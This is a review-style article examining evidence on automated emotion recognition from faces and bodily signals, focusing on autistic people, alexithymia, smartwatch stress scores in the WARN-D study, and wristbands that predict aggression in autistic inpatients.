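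Psychologists disagree about how reliably emotions co-occur with their predicted facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies that had coded full expressions, found an average co-occurrence of .13, and concluded that emotions and their predicted expressions have no meaningful association. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues from the same analyses that the association is substantial, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

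Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a strong association. In the pooled analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite, the correlation between emotion and expression averaged .31. That is respectable for psychology, where most behaviour has many causes, and it is good evidence that the two are connected. But it means that one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other, which is far too little for a carer to infer what a particular person feels at a particular moment.

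Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and their colleagues offer a more ambitious reply in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan. They identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, then used a neural network to measure which of 36 facial actions made up each one. If they are right, a face can carry information about feelings without matching any of six standard poses, and software that detects only those poses misses some of that information. Barrett and colleagues accept that facial movements might become diagnostic of emotion if researchers measured them in enough detail and together with the situation. But a pattern across thousands of videos does not establish how often a program would be right about one face, and a camera that records only the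 face does not capture the situation.

### How autistic adults express anger, happiness and sadness

Earlier studies disagreed about whether autistic people's expressions are stronger or weaker than other people's. Many relied on non-autistic observers' impressions, and others used electrodes that typically covered only two muscle groups. *Mismatching Expressions* (Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a University of Birmingham study, measured the whole face. The researchers recorded 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ. Each person posed anger, happiness and sadness 16 times in each of two tasks, giving 4,896 recordings in total.

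In the cued task, participants held a neutral face at the first beep, changed to an expression of the emotion at a second beep three seconds later, and returned to neutral at a third. In the spoken task, they said "my name is Jo and I'm a scientist" while showing the emotion. The researchers asked participants to imagine the feeling as strongly as possible and to think about what their own genuine expression looks like.

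An iPhone projected more than 30,000 infrared dots onto each face, and Apple's software used them to score movements such as "brow down" and "mouth smile" from 0 to 1. The team compared 44 of these movements. They also measured how jerky the motion was, after transferring every recording to the same virtual face so that differences in face shape could not affect the result.

| Emotion | Main differences in the autistic group | Movements that differed at the peak of the cued expression | Movements that differed on average while speaking |
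|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Less lowering of the brows, more movement of the mouth | 2 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Happiness | A smaller smile, with less movement around the eyes, cheeks and brows | 20 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Sadness | More raising of the upper lip | 1 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The researchers had expected jerkier movement in the autistic group, as earlier studies had found for the arms and head. They saw it around the mouth in cued anger, but not in any of the spoken expressions. Autistic participants therefore used different parts of the face, rather than simply being more or less expressive. This difference was clearest for happiness. For sadness, the two groups moved most of the face in much the same way.

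Even a modest difference of this kind could cause a classifier to make errors. For example, software might score anger as 0.7 times the brow movement plus 0.3 times the lip movement, and report anger at 0.5 or above. A non-autistic woman with a brow score of 0.8 and a lip score of 0.3 gets 0.65, so the software reports anger. An autistic woman who moves her face just as much overall, but with 0.4 in the brow and 0.7 in the lip, gets 0.49, so the software does not report anger. Subtracting her resting face, as Superpower Glass does, would not help, because her resting face does not cause the error.

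A single version of the software retrained on autistic people's faces would probably still misread many of them, because the autistic participants also differed more from one another than the non-autistic participants did. Software that learned each user's own expressions would have a better chance of reading them correctly.

Keating and colleagues did not test whether software or other people would misread these recordings. All the expressions were posed. Participants had to follow detailed instructions and, in one task, speak, and the autistic group's average IQ was 113, so the results may not apply to autistic people with an intellectual disability or little speech, whose carers may have the most use for such software.

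Evidence about spontaneous expressions is less clear. Keating and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which autistic people's happy expressions were harder to recognise only when posed. However, *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*, a review of the measurement methods, describes numerous studies in which non-autistic people rated autistic people's spontaneous expressions as odd, stilted or mechanical. These ratings do not show that the observers misjudged the feelings being expressed.

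### The part played by alexithymia

Some of what researchers have attributed to autism may instead come from alexithymia, a difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions that is common among autistic people but also occurs in others. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 100, where higher scores mean more difficulty, the autistic group in Birmingham averaged 62 and the non-autistic group 43. The table shows the differences that remained after the researchers accounted for these scores in their statistical models.

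In the spoken task, people with higher alexithymia scores smiled more when posing anger and turned their mouths down more when posing happiness, so the two expressions looked more alike. In a follow-up analysis, alexithymia helped predict this overlap in both tasks, but autistic traits did not. Earlier researchers had reported that autistic children's expressions were less distinct and attributed this to autism, without accounting for alexithymia.

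This causes developers problems with both the recordings and the labels. To train software to recognize anger in one person's face, they would normally record the face and ask the person how they feel. Someone with strong alexithymia may have a more ambiguous expression and may also find the question hard to answer. If the software's output differs from the self-report, developers can't assume that either is correct.

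If an observer supplies the label instead, the original problem returns, because observers can misread expressions. Barrett and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which researchers gave babies a biscuit, took it away and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger. Members of the team later concluded that such movements were signs of distress in general. A parent or carer who knows someone well may do better than a stranger, but software trained on their labels learns their interpretation, including any mistakes.

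### Classifying home videos by diagnosis

Other developers try to detect autism from facial expressions. This may not work even if autistic and non-autistic people's expressions differ on average. In *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production* (2022), Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues considered it unclear whether unusual expressions in autism reflect a true diagnostic difference or just the variety found among people in general.

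*Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos* (Rasool, 2026, JMIR AI) reports a test on 100 home videos, half of which showed autistic children. The videos came from GuessWhat, the phone game in which a child imitates faces. A facial model sorted video frames into seven emotion categories and gave a probability for each choice. A classifier then used these outputs to predict whether the child was autistic.

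Trained and vetted crowd workers labelled frames where the facial model made no prediction or its probability fell below a set threshold. At the highest threshold, 0.9, the system used their labels for 597 of the 1,000 frames. The AI-only version had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above guessing, and the version with human labels reached 0.76. Sensitivity rose, though not steadily, from 0.51 at the lowest threshold to 0.66 at the highest. At a sensitivity of 0.66, the system would miss 17 of the 50 autistic children.

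These figures are imprecise because each group had only 50 videos. If the videos are independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.65 for the AI-only version and 0.67 to 0.85 for the version with human labels. The software's own emotion features may therefore have carried no usable information about diagnosis. The human labels apparently did, so the videos contained relevant signs that the software missed.

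It is unclear why people did better. They may have read the expressions more accurately, or they may only have filled gaps where the software had found no usable face. A worker might also have sensed that a child was autistic and therefore labelled the face differently. Rasool describes the findings as exploratory and cautions that they do not isolate the effect of the human labels. Replacing the same number of frames at random would show whether it matters that people labelled the uncertain ones.

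These figures don't measure how accurately the software recognised emotions, because the reference label was the child's diagnosis. If autistic and non-autistic children smiled and frowned equally often during the game, a program that labelled every expression correctly would have an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. A program that mistook only the autistic children's smiles for neutral faces would have a high AUROC, because its errors would separate the two groups. To measure how well the software recognises emotions, researchers would have to compare its labels with evidence about the children's emotions, such as the expression each child was trying to make.

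The result also applies only to this classifier and its seven fixed categories. General multimodal models, which accept images and video as well as text, may do better or worse on autistic people's faces. They would need the same kind of test, with separate scores for autistic and non-autistic people.

### Whose expressions set the standard?

The autistic sociologist Damian Milton introduced the term "double empathy problem" in 2012, when researchers mostly attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in autistic people. In Milton's view, a non-autistic person who cannot tell that an autistic colleague is annoyed has failed in the same way as an autistic person who misses a hint.

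The Birmingham results fit this idea, and Keating and colleagues suggest that autistic and non-autistic faces may be "speaking a different language". They also tested how well participants recognised emotions from moving dots that traced the faces of actors speaking angrily, happily or sadly. Non-autistic participants whose own facial expressions while speaking were more consistent recognised the actors' emotions better, and this consistency accounted for 42% of the variation in non-autistic participants' scores. No feature of autistic participants' expressions predicted their scores, but IQ accounted for 23% of the variation. The researchers suggest that autistic people may rely more on learned rules, such as "a furrowed brow means anger". This is still a hypothesis, because the study had only about 25 people in each group.

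There is some evidence of difficulty in the other direction too. *Differences Between Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults in the Recognition of Anger*, an earlier study, raises the possibility that a face has to move faster before autistic people see it as angry. Neither study tested the central prediction of the double empathy account, that each group should read its own members' expressions better than the other group's. To test that, researchers would need to show both groups' expressions to both groups.

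Autistic scholars have objected that research and treatment take non-autistic behaviour as the standard and count any departure from it as an error. Emotion recognition software can learn this standard from its reference labels. If non-autistic raters label the training images and see an autistic man's happy face as blank, they will record "neutral" as the correct answer. Software that always gives this answer will score 100% against their labels, even though it misreads him. More data from the same raters would make the software repeat this error more consistently.

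Treatment plans often teach autistic people to recognise stock faces for each emotion, but Barrett and colleagues report that this training does not carry over well to real life. In *NeuroBridge*, Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) argue that most tools and therapies in this area pressure autistic people to conform to non-autistic norms, which many find exhausting and inauthentic.

### Tools that autistic people choose or help design

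The objection is strongest when someone else decides to use the software, as when a school points a camera at a class. It is weaker when an autistic adult wants a second opinion on a puzzling message. Haroon and colleagues cite research in which autistic workers preferred a language model to human colleagues for help with communication, because it was convenient, neutral and private. In an earlier project by Haroon and colleagues, autistic users found it convenient to ask a language model in a messaging app what someone meant.

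Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that these tools still help autistic people adapt to everyone else. But a person can think the world should be more accommodating and also want help dealing with it now. For software that analyses the user's own face, giving users a choice would mean at least letting them correct its labels, decide who sees them and switch it off.

Involving autistic people in design can also improve research in practical ways. Before the Birmingham team collected data, autistic advisers suggested shorter blocks to reduce fatigue, a task order that would be easier on the facial muscles, and a set-up that worked for people sitting down. Tired participants might have produced weaker expressions, which the researchers could have mistaken for a feature of autism.

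NeuroBridge, which Haroon and colleagues built at Tufts University, applies the double empathy problem more literally by training non-autistic people. The user chats by text with Julia, a character run by a language model and designed to be direct and literal, as many autistic people are. The system offers three versions of each message the user writes, which differ in tone or clarity. If the user picks "Can you open the window?", which could be a request or a question about ability, Julia asks what they mean. The system then explains the misunderstanding and suggests clearer wording. Other conversations cover figures of speech, ambiguous emoji and direct remarks that seem rude. A board of autistic advisers checked the scenarios and commented on the system throughout its development.

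Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34, recruited from a university setting, tried it. Afterwards, all of them described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others". They generally found the feedback constructive, though it sometimes made them defensive. This is early evidence about the attitudes of people who had just finished a lesson on the subject, and it does not establish that they would communicate better with an autistic person. Most participants also thought the portrayal of autism was accurate, which the researchers took as a warning that users may readily believe an AI system's misrepresentations of disability.

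NeuroBridge doesn't involve emotion recognition, but developers could apply its approach to faces. Keating and colleagues think their measurements could help autistic and non-autistic people recognise each other's emotions, and they have made the data public. A training program could show non-autistic people, for example, that an autistic friend's anger may show more around the mouth than in the brows. The recorded expressions were posed and varied widely between autistic people, so the program would have to avoid teaching a new stereotype.

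## Can heart rate and sweating reveal an emotion? Laboratory findings and a smartwatch study

People can fake a smile, and software trained on non-autistic people's faces may misread an autistic person's. Some developers have therefore turned to signals that are harder to control, mainly heart rate and sweating, which a wristband can record all day. Both change with emotion, but they also change when someone climbs stairs, drinks coffee or is out in warm weather. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern.

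### How the body produces the signals

The autonomic nervous system adjusts the heart, sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch mostly prepares the body to use energy, and its parasympathetic branch mostly helps it rest and recover.

Electrodermal activity comes from sympathetic nerves, which make the sweat glands fill their ducts with salty fluid. The fluid conducts electricity, so a small voltage between two electrodes drives more current through the skin. Skin conductance drifts over minutes and also rises briefly, starting a second or more after a stimulus such as a loud noise. Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Intraindividual Variability Matters* that exciting pictures tend to cause larger rises than neutral ones, whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Sweating is therefore better evidence of arousal than of valence.

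The sympathetic branch speeds up the heart and the parasympathetic branch slows it down. Heart rate also rises slightly as a person breathes in and falls as they breathe out. If a man's shortest gap between beats is 780 milliseconds while he breathes in, and his longest is 850 while he breathes out, the difference of 70 milliseconds is one measure of his heart rate variability. Under stress the parasympathetic branch often becomes less active, so the heart beats faster and more evenly, but this also happens when a person stands up.

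### What a wristband records

In a laboratory, researchers usually measure skin conductance at the fingers or palm, where sweat glands are dense, and record heartbeats with electrodes on the chest. The wrist has fewer sweat glands, and many watches do not measure sweating. Most watches detect the pulse by shining green light into the skin. Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the wrist, and the extra blood absorbs more of the light. Software uses the resulting dips in the returning light to estimate when each heartbeat occurred.

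Small timing errors affect heart rate variability much more than heart rate. Suppose a heart beats exactly every 800 milliseconds, and the software places one beat 30 milliseconds late. It will record gaps of 830 and 770 milliseconds. The average gap is still 800 milliseconds, or 75 beats a minute, but the two gaps now differ by 60 milliseconds when they should be equal. A loose strap or a moving hand can cause many such errors.

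Even a perfect recording would have several possible explanations.

| Influence | Typical effect on the heart | Typical effect on skin conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Faster and less variable | Rises |
| Heat | Faster | Rises |
| Caffeine | Depends on the dose and the person's habits | May rise |
| Standing up | Faster and less variable | Small or brief change |
| Beta-blockers, taken for high blood pressure or anxiety | Slower | Little direct effect |
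| Some older antidepressants and allergy medicines | Faster | Falls |
| Poor sensor contact | False or missing beats | Sudden jumps or gaps |

A motion sensor helps rule out exercise as the cause of a reading, because the software can discard data recorded while the wearer is moving. But this also discards some emotional moments, such as when an angry person paces around a room. Motion sensors also can't detect whether the wearer has had coffee or medication, which can affect heart rate too.

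Skin colour may affect optical sensors, because melanin absorbs green light and darker skin returns a weaker signal. Studies disagree about how much this reduces accuracy, and the effect may vary between devices. Sweat sensors are limited by the fact that some healthy people's skin conductance barely changes even when something startles them. Researchers can accidentally hide this by averaging only the trials that produced a response. If a woman hears ten loud noises and responds to two of them, each time by 0.5 microsiemens (the unit of conductance), the average of those two responses is 0.5, but the average across all ten noises is 0.1.

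### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

According to the fingerprint hypothesis, each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes. Fear, for example, might raise heart rate and sweating and cool the skin. The pattern could vary somewhat each time, but it would have to recur across people and situations and be uncommon in other emotions.

A rival view, the populations hypothesis, holds that bodily responses during an emotion depend on what the body needs to do. A man who shouts at another driver needs more energy than one who sits silently while his boss criticises him, though both are angry. On this view, "anger" is a group of varied bodily states that people treat as similar, and physical patterns differ within an emotion and overlap between emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose team also reviewed the evidence on faces, developed the best-known version of this theory.

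If the fingerprint hypothesis is right, a company could train one model and sell it to people who weren't in the training data. Under the populations hypothesis, a model would at least need to learn each wearer's patterns and the situations they occur in.

The largest test, *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), had Barrett as a senior author and pooled about 200 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants. Researchers in those studies had provoked an emotion, for example with a film clip or by harassing people during a task, and compared bodily signals with a baseline taken beforehand. There was enough data to assess 35 pairings of a signal with an emotion or a neutral task, and the signal's average change was clear in 22 of them.

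| Emotion | Signals with a clear average rise |
|---|---|
| Anger | Heart rate, blood pressure, blood pumped per minute, breathing rate, skin conductance |
| Fear | Heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, skin conductance |
| Happiness | Heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, skin conductance |
| Sadness | Heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate |
| Disgust | Skin conductance |

A rise in heart rate is thus evidence that something has happened, but it fits at least four emotions. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a separate meta-analysis, describes heart rate as more closely tied to valence and skin conductance to arousal. Even so, a watch could not tell happiness from anger by a faster pulse alone.

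The same emotion also produced different results in different studies. For 16 of the 35 combinations, sampling error could not explain at least 30% of the variation between results. The method of provoking the emotion, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of this variation. The average effects may also be too large, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. When Siegel and colleagues assumed severe publication bias, the average effect of sadness fell from 0.30 to 0.14 standard deviations, and the effect of anger fell from 0.51 to 0.35.

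A combination of signals might still distinguish one emotion from another, so the team trained a classifier on several at once. It detected anger fairly well, but it labelled other emotions as anger nearly as often. The test was weak because more than half of the values were missing and the researchers had to estimate them. Data on heart rate variability, which many consumer devices rely on, came from only 18 studies, compared with 110 for heart rate.

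People who think emotions have distinct bodily patterns can cite an earlier review of 134 studies by the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, Kreibig found that anger raised heart rate and lowered heart rate variability in most studies. Siegel and colleagues object that the review identified the most common direction of change without giving larger studies more weight. Even a consistent rise in heart rate would not be enough for a detector to identify anger, since fear raises heart rate too.

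Some laboratories have successfully trained software to distinguish several emotions using bodily signals. Siegel and colleagues describe two such experiments that used the same music and films. Each classifier succeeded with its own participants, but the two relied on different patterns. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* points out that researchers usually choose stimuli that separate the emotions as clearly as possible. A classifier that works under those conditions may have little success with the less distinct emotions of everyday life.

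### Patterns in daily life

Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) studied the question outside the laboratory in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*. Fifty-two people wore chest sensors for eight hours a day on about 14 days. Whenever the gap between heartbeats changed sharply while the person was still, a phone app asked them to rate their valence and arousal and describe their feelings in their own words. The usual trigger was a change of 167 milliseconds within eight seconds. For someone with a pulse of 75 beats per minute, that could mean a rise to about 95.

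The researchers analysed data from 46 of the participants. For each person, software grouped these moments by six measures of heart function, without using the emotion reports, and found between three and eight recurring patterns. People used the same words for moments with different patterns, and the most common pattern across participants included moments described as "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored". If the fingerprint hypothesis were right, each pattern should have gone with particular feelings.

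The ratings gave the same result. Valence differed between patterns in two of the 46 people, and arousal differed in four. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two for each. Posture was more strongly related to the heart patterns than feelings were, even though the app had excluded moments just after a change of posture.

These results are evidence against a watch that identifies emotions from heart activity, but they do not rule out every detector. The study included only moments when the heartbeat changed a lot, so it could not compare them with moments when the heartbeat was steady. The analysis did not include sweating. The software also identified the most common heart patterns, which may not be the ones that best distinguish a person's feelings. A model trained on that person's own reports might do better.

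### Looking at seconds and at single people

Most of the older experiments averaged the body's response over a whole task. An emotion may last only a few seconds, so averaging over 90 seconds could erase its pattern. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, looked for shorter patterns in 45 healthy older adults. The participants watched five clips, each about 90 seconds long and chosen to cause awe, sadness, amusement, disgust or nurturant love. The amusing clip showed a baby laughing at someone ripping paper, and the disgusting one showed the removal of ear wax.

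The team recorded heart activity, breathing, skin temperature and skin conductance every second. Software found five bodily states, each usually lasting several seconds, and the pattern of states differed between the clips. Weaker versions of these states also appeared and faded while people sat quietly. This is the best evidence here for the view that emotions have an orderly bodily component that averages can miss.

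However, each emotion had only one clip, so the states may identify the clip rather than the emotion, as in some EEG datasets. A sad scene in a hospital differs from a film of landscapes in pace, sound and suspense, any of which could change a viewer's breathing.

Averaging across people can mislead as well. Suppose three people each look at three intense pictures, and their skin responses are as follows.

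| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages suggest that intense pictures all produce the same response, but nobody in the table responded that way.

Koppold and colleagues tested whether this happens in real data by reanalysing two samples, of 695 and 64 people, who had viewed pictures, listened to sounds or imagined scenes. They first averaged skin responses across the 483 people in the main picture-viewing sample. Moments with similar arousal ratings tended to have similar averaged responses, with a correlation of 0.55 between the two kinds of similarity, which supports the fingerprint hypothesis.

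They then compared each person's moments with one another before averaging, and the results favoured the populations hypothesis. They modelled this hypothesis by assuming that calm moments produce similar skin responses and intense moments produce varied ones. The overall patterns from the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.08). The second method also matched individual participants better across tasks.

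Some of this variation may be noise. A response cannot fall below zero, so strong responses can vary more than weak ones. People also get used to pictures as an experiment goes on. But a wristband is used to judge what one person is feeling at one moment, so the variation is a problem whatever the cause.

A company could avoid much of this dispute if its watch reported wearers' stress levels, as many watches already do, instead of trying to name their emotions.

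### Three months with a Garmin watch

WARN-D, a research project based at Leiden University, aims to build an early-warning system for depression. It recruited about 2,000 students in the Netherlands and gave them a Garmin vívosmart 4 to wear for 85 days. Four times a day, a phone app asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel stressed right now", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). This method is called ecological momentary assessment. With a further survey on Sundays, each student could give up to 352 sets of answers.

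Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, compared students' answers with their smartwatch readings. They set aside some students for later prediction studies and dropped those with too little usable data, leaving 781 for the analysis of tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep.

The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, heart rate variability and movement but not sweating. Garmin describes scores up to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium and 76 to 100 as high. It keeps the exact formula secret. For each survey, the researchers averaged the scores from the 15 minutes before it and the 15 minutes after.

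Comparing students with one another would mix up stress with fitness, resting pulse and personal habits in answering questions. The model therefore separates differences within a student from differences between students:

watch score = starting level + 0.49 × (stress now − the student's own average) + 0.56 × (the student's average − the group's average) + time of day + personal adjustments + error

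The personal adjustments let each student have a different usual score and a different link between score and feeling. The figure of 0.49 is the average link within a student (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.63).

If a student answers 1 (no stress) at midday on Monday and 7 (the most stress the scale allows) at midday on Tuesday, the model predicts that her watch score will rise by 6 × 0.49, or about 3 points out of 100. That rise would be too small to see, because the model's typical error is nearly 22 points. The narrow confidence interval means that the researchers measured the link precisely, but the link is very weak.

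The score varied far more with time of day than with reported stress. It averaged about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning, roughly six times the predicted difference between the calmest and most stressed answers. Without time of day in the model, reported stress explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the score.

The link also differed from student to student, with a standard deviation of 1.29. If these individual links follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 35% of students would have a watch score that tends to fall when they feel more stressed.

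The watch did better on tiredness and better still on sleep. Its "body battery" score is meant to show how much energy the wearer has left, so it should fall as tiredness rises. For sleep, the researchers compared the hours the watch recorded with the student's answer to "Last night, I slept well".

| | Stress | Tiredness | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch reading | Stress score, 0–100 | Body battery, 0–100 | Hours asleep |
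| Change in reading per point on the question | +0.49 | −1.55 | +0.33 hours (20 minutes) |
| Change from 1 to 7 on the question | +2.9 | −9.3 | +2 hours |
| Typical error | 21.7 | 20.5 | 1.3 hours |
| Standardised link, where 0 is none | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.26 |

The change across the full scale is larger than the typical error only for sleep. The University of Marburg's *New publication* (2025), a summary from Siepe's own institution, overstates this result when it says that the watches could accurately detect how well people slept. A standardised link of 0.26 does not justify that claim, and the watch measured how long students slept, which does not determine how well they slept.

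### Why the score and the feeling differed

The result held when Siepe and colleagues repeated the stress analysis with periods from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after the survey. Across these 15 versions, the change per point of reported stress ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Using roughly the highest score in each period instead of the average raised the typical figure only from 0.46 to 0.59. Age, gender and depression at the start of the study made no meaningful difference to the link. The researchers did not compare students by skin tone.

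One explanation is that the score tracks arousal rather than felt stress. A student's heart may race equally before an exam or a first date, but she might say she is stressed only before the exam. Siepe and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked similar sensor measures to positive as well as negative feelings. They also cite an experiment by Guan and colleagues with the same Garmin model, in which heart rate and stress scores rose after a vaccination even in people who reported no side effects. The watch probably detected a real change in the body, but it would have been wrong to interpret that change as emotional stress.

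This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking people how activated they feel as well as how stressed. Even if it is correct, the watch may not be a fully reliable measure of activation. Hoemann and colleagues asked people about arousal and found little relation between their answers and the kind of change in the heart.

Errors in both measures could also weaken the link, since one question is a crude way to measure stress, but random error alone is unlikely to explain the weak result. If the true correlation within a student were 0.3, random error would have to make up about 91% of the variation in both the answers and the scores to reduce it to the observed 0.026.

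Garmin's processing may add a different kind of error. About 57% of the stress scores were 25 or lower, and the researchers found an unnatural break in the distribution at exactly 25, the top of the resting range. They speculate that Garmin adjusts the scores to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed, which would discard information. If researchers had the raw times between heartbeats, they could calculate their own scores and publish the method.

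Garmin launched the watch in 2018. Newer sensors may time the pulse better, so these figures may not apply to every watch now on sale. But a better sensor solves only the measurement problem. Hoemann and colleagues used chest electrodes, which time heartbeats much more accurately than an optical watch, and still could not match heart patterns to feelings.

A stronger defence is that the students were rarely very stressed. They rated their stress at 2.4 out of 7 on average, and WARN-D had excluded people with moderate or severe depression and those already in treatment for it. A watch that cannot distinguish mild stress from calm might still detect a panic attack. The study captured few moments that extreme, so testing this would require a separate study of people who have them.

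Two groups of students took part in winter and two in summer. The link for stress was weaker in the summer groups, and zero in one of them, but the links for tiredness and sleep were stronger. Heat and summer routines may explain the difference, but Siepe and colleagues know of no research that does. A company that tested a stress-tracking product only in winter could overestimate how well it works in summer.

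### Predicting illness instead of naming a feeling

A watch score that does not match how people feel now might still predict how they will be in three months. Someone becoming depressed may sleep at odd hours and stop exercising, which could change their heart rate long before they call themselves stressed. Siepe and colleagues argue that the scores could be useful for prediction because they differ from self-reports, since a watch that repeated what people already report would add nothing to a questionnaire.

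That is possible, but the difference could also come mostly from coffee, posture and noise. To find out, researchers would have to predict later depression in new students, first from questionnaires alone and then with the watch data added, and see whether the predictions improved. WARN-D is well designed for this because it follows students after the three months of monitoring, and the team has reserved some of them for building and checking predictions. The 2025 paper examined only links between measurements from the same moment.

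Earlier results are somewhat encouraging, but none is good evidence yet that a stress score can warn of depression. Siepe and colleagues describe a study in which Price and colleagues used wristband movement records to predict depressive symptoms. The results were mixed, and some predictions were no better than chance. Another study linked later bedtimes to a range of mental health problems, which fits the finding that the watch was most informative about sleep. A third used Garmin stress scores to follow change during psychotherapy, but reported on only seven patients.

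Researchers would also have to test the watch on patients. Siegel and colleagues left out clinical samples, Hoemann and colleagues excluded people with mental illness, and Pasquini and colleagues excluded anyone taking medication that might affect the signals. These exclusions make results easier to interpret, but many people who might use such a device in mental health care take such medication. A wristband that warns staff of aggression in autistic inpatients would likewise have to be tested on those patients, to see whether aggression follows the warning.

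### Signals that are hard to withhold

A person who does not want to discuss their mood can skip a survey question or say they are fine. The WARN-D students missed about a third of their surveys. It is harder to hide a pulse from a smartwatch. Slow breathing can raise heart rate variability for a few minutes, but nobody can keep it up all day, and the watch can produce 480 stress scores in 24 hours.

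A volunteer in a study can avoid monitoring by taking the watch off. That is harder for an employee whose company pays a bonus for wearing one, and hardly possible for a child or a hospital patient whose carers have decided that the band stays on. People may also agree to one use of their data and get another. For example, if a woman shares her heart data to track her sleep, a future model could use the same recordings to estimate her risk of depression.

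Inaccurate stress scores can still do harm. Suppose a manager sees a score of 80 and decides an employee can't cope with a promotion. The employee may have had two coffees or just climbed the stairs, but because the formula is secret, he would struggle to prove the score wrong. The European Union already bans most uses of signals such as heart rate and sweating to infer workers' emotions, but a ban doesn't help someone who never learns that the inference was made.

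Showing wearers the numbers carries a smaller risk. WARN-D excluded students who said they would find the watch's calorie estimates stressful. A stress warning could also worry people, and the results from the students who took part suggest it would often appear when they felt calm. A sensible design would let wearers hide the score, keep the raw recordings on their own device, and give their own account of how they feel more weight than the watch's reading.

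## A wristband that predicts aggression in autistic inpatients

Some autistic young people hit others, bite themselves or bang their heads so often that they need psychiatric hospital care. Many of them speak little and may be unable to tell staff that something hurts or that a room is too loud, so an episode can seem to start without warning. *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya et al., 2023) cites estimates that up to 80% of autistic children and adolescents show aggressive behaviour, a term it uses to include self-injury, tantrums and meltdowns. Between 30% and 40% are minimally verbal. Families stop taking a child to places where an outburst would be dangerous, and injured staff take sick leave or resign.

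SFARI's *Predicting aggression with wearable biosensors* (2019) describes focus groups in which parents suggested that one minute's warning could be enough to redirect their child, offer support and make the surroundings safer. To give that warning, a wristband would only have to predict aggression. It would not have to identify what the wearer was feeling, which the student smartwatch study suggests is very hard.

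### The 2019 pilot

Matthew Goodwin of Northeastern University and his colleagues first tried to predict aggression with a wristband on one specialised inpatient unit, with 20 autistic patients aged 6 to 17, of whom 85% were minimally verbal. In 69 sessions, the patients wore the Empatica E4, which records pulse, electrodermal activity and movement, while researchers watched them and noted each attack on another person. The software used three minutes of recordings to estimate the probability that the patient would attack someone in the next minute. It used logistic regression, a simple formula that multiplies each feature of the recordings by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

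A single model shared by all the patients had an AUROC of 0.71. Models trained on one patient's data averaged 0.84, which suggested that the warning signs differ from person to person. SFARI, the autism research programme of the Simons Foundation, described the 0.84 as an average accuracy of 84%, but AUROC is not accuracy, and a nurse could not work out from it how many warnings would be right.

Attacks often come in clusters, so a model might predict them well from the timing of the last one alone. *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents* (Bergwerff, Buisman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pilot tested for this, and that models that included bodily and motion signals did better than timing alone.

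### Seventy patients in four hospitals

For the 2023 study, the team enrolled 86 new patients at four hospitals and analysed data from 70 of them, aged 5 to 19. Nearly half were minimally verbal and 43% had an intellectual disability. Research staff followed them through lessons, therapy, meals and free time, and used a phone app synchronised with the wristband to log the start and end of every episode. They recorded 6,665 episodes in 497 hours.

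| Behaviour | Episodes | Median length | Median per patient | Most by one patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 3,983 | 2 seconds | 2 | 1,318 |
| Tantrums and meltdowns | 2,063 | 10 seconds | 8 | 371 |
| Aggression towards others | 619 | 2 seconds | 1 | 27 |

The reference labels are a strength of the study because they record behaviour, such as hand-biting, and observers can agree on behaviour much more easily than on feelings. When a second observer independently coded a fifth of the episodes, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.86 for aggression towards others to 0.95 for tantrums and meltdowns.

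However, the data are very uneven across patients. One patient accounted for a third of all self-injury, and half the patients attacked other people once or not at all.

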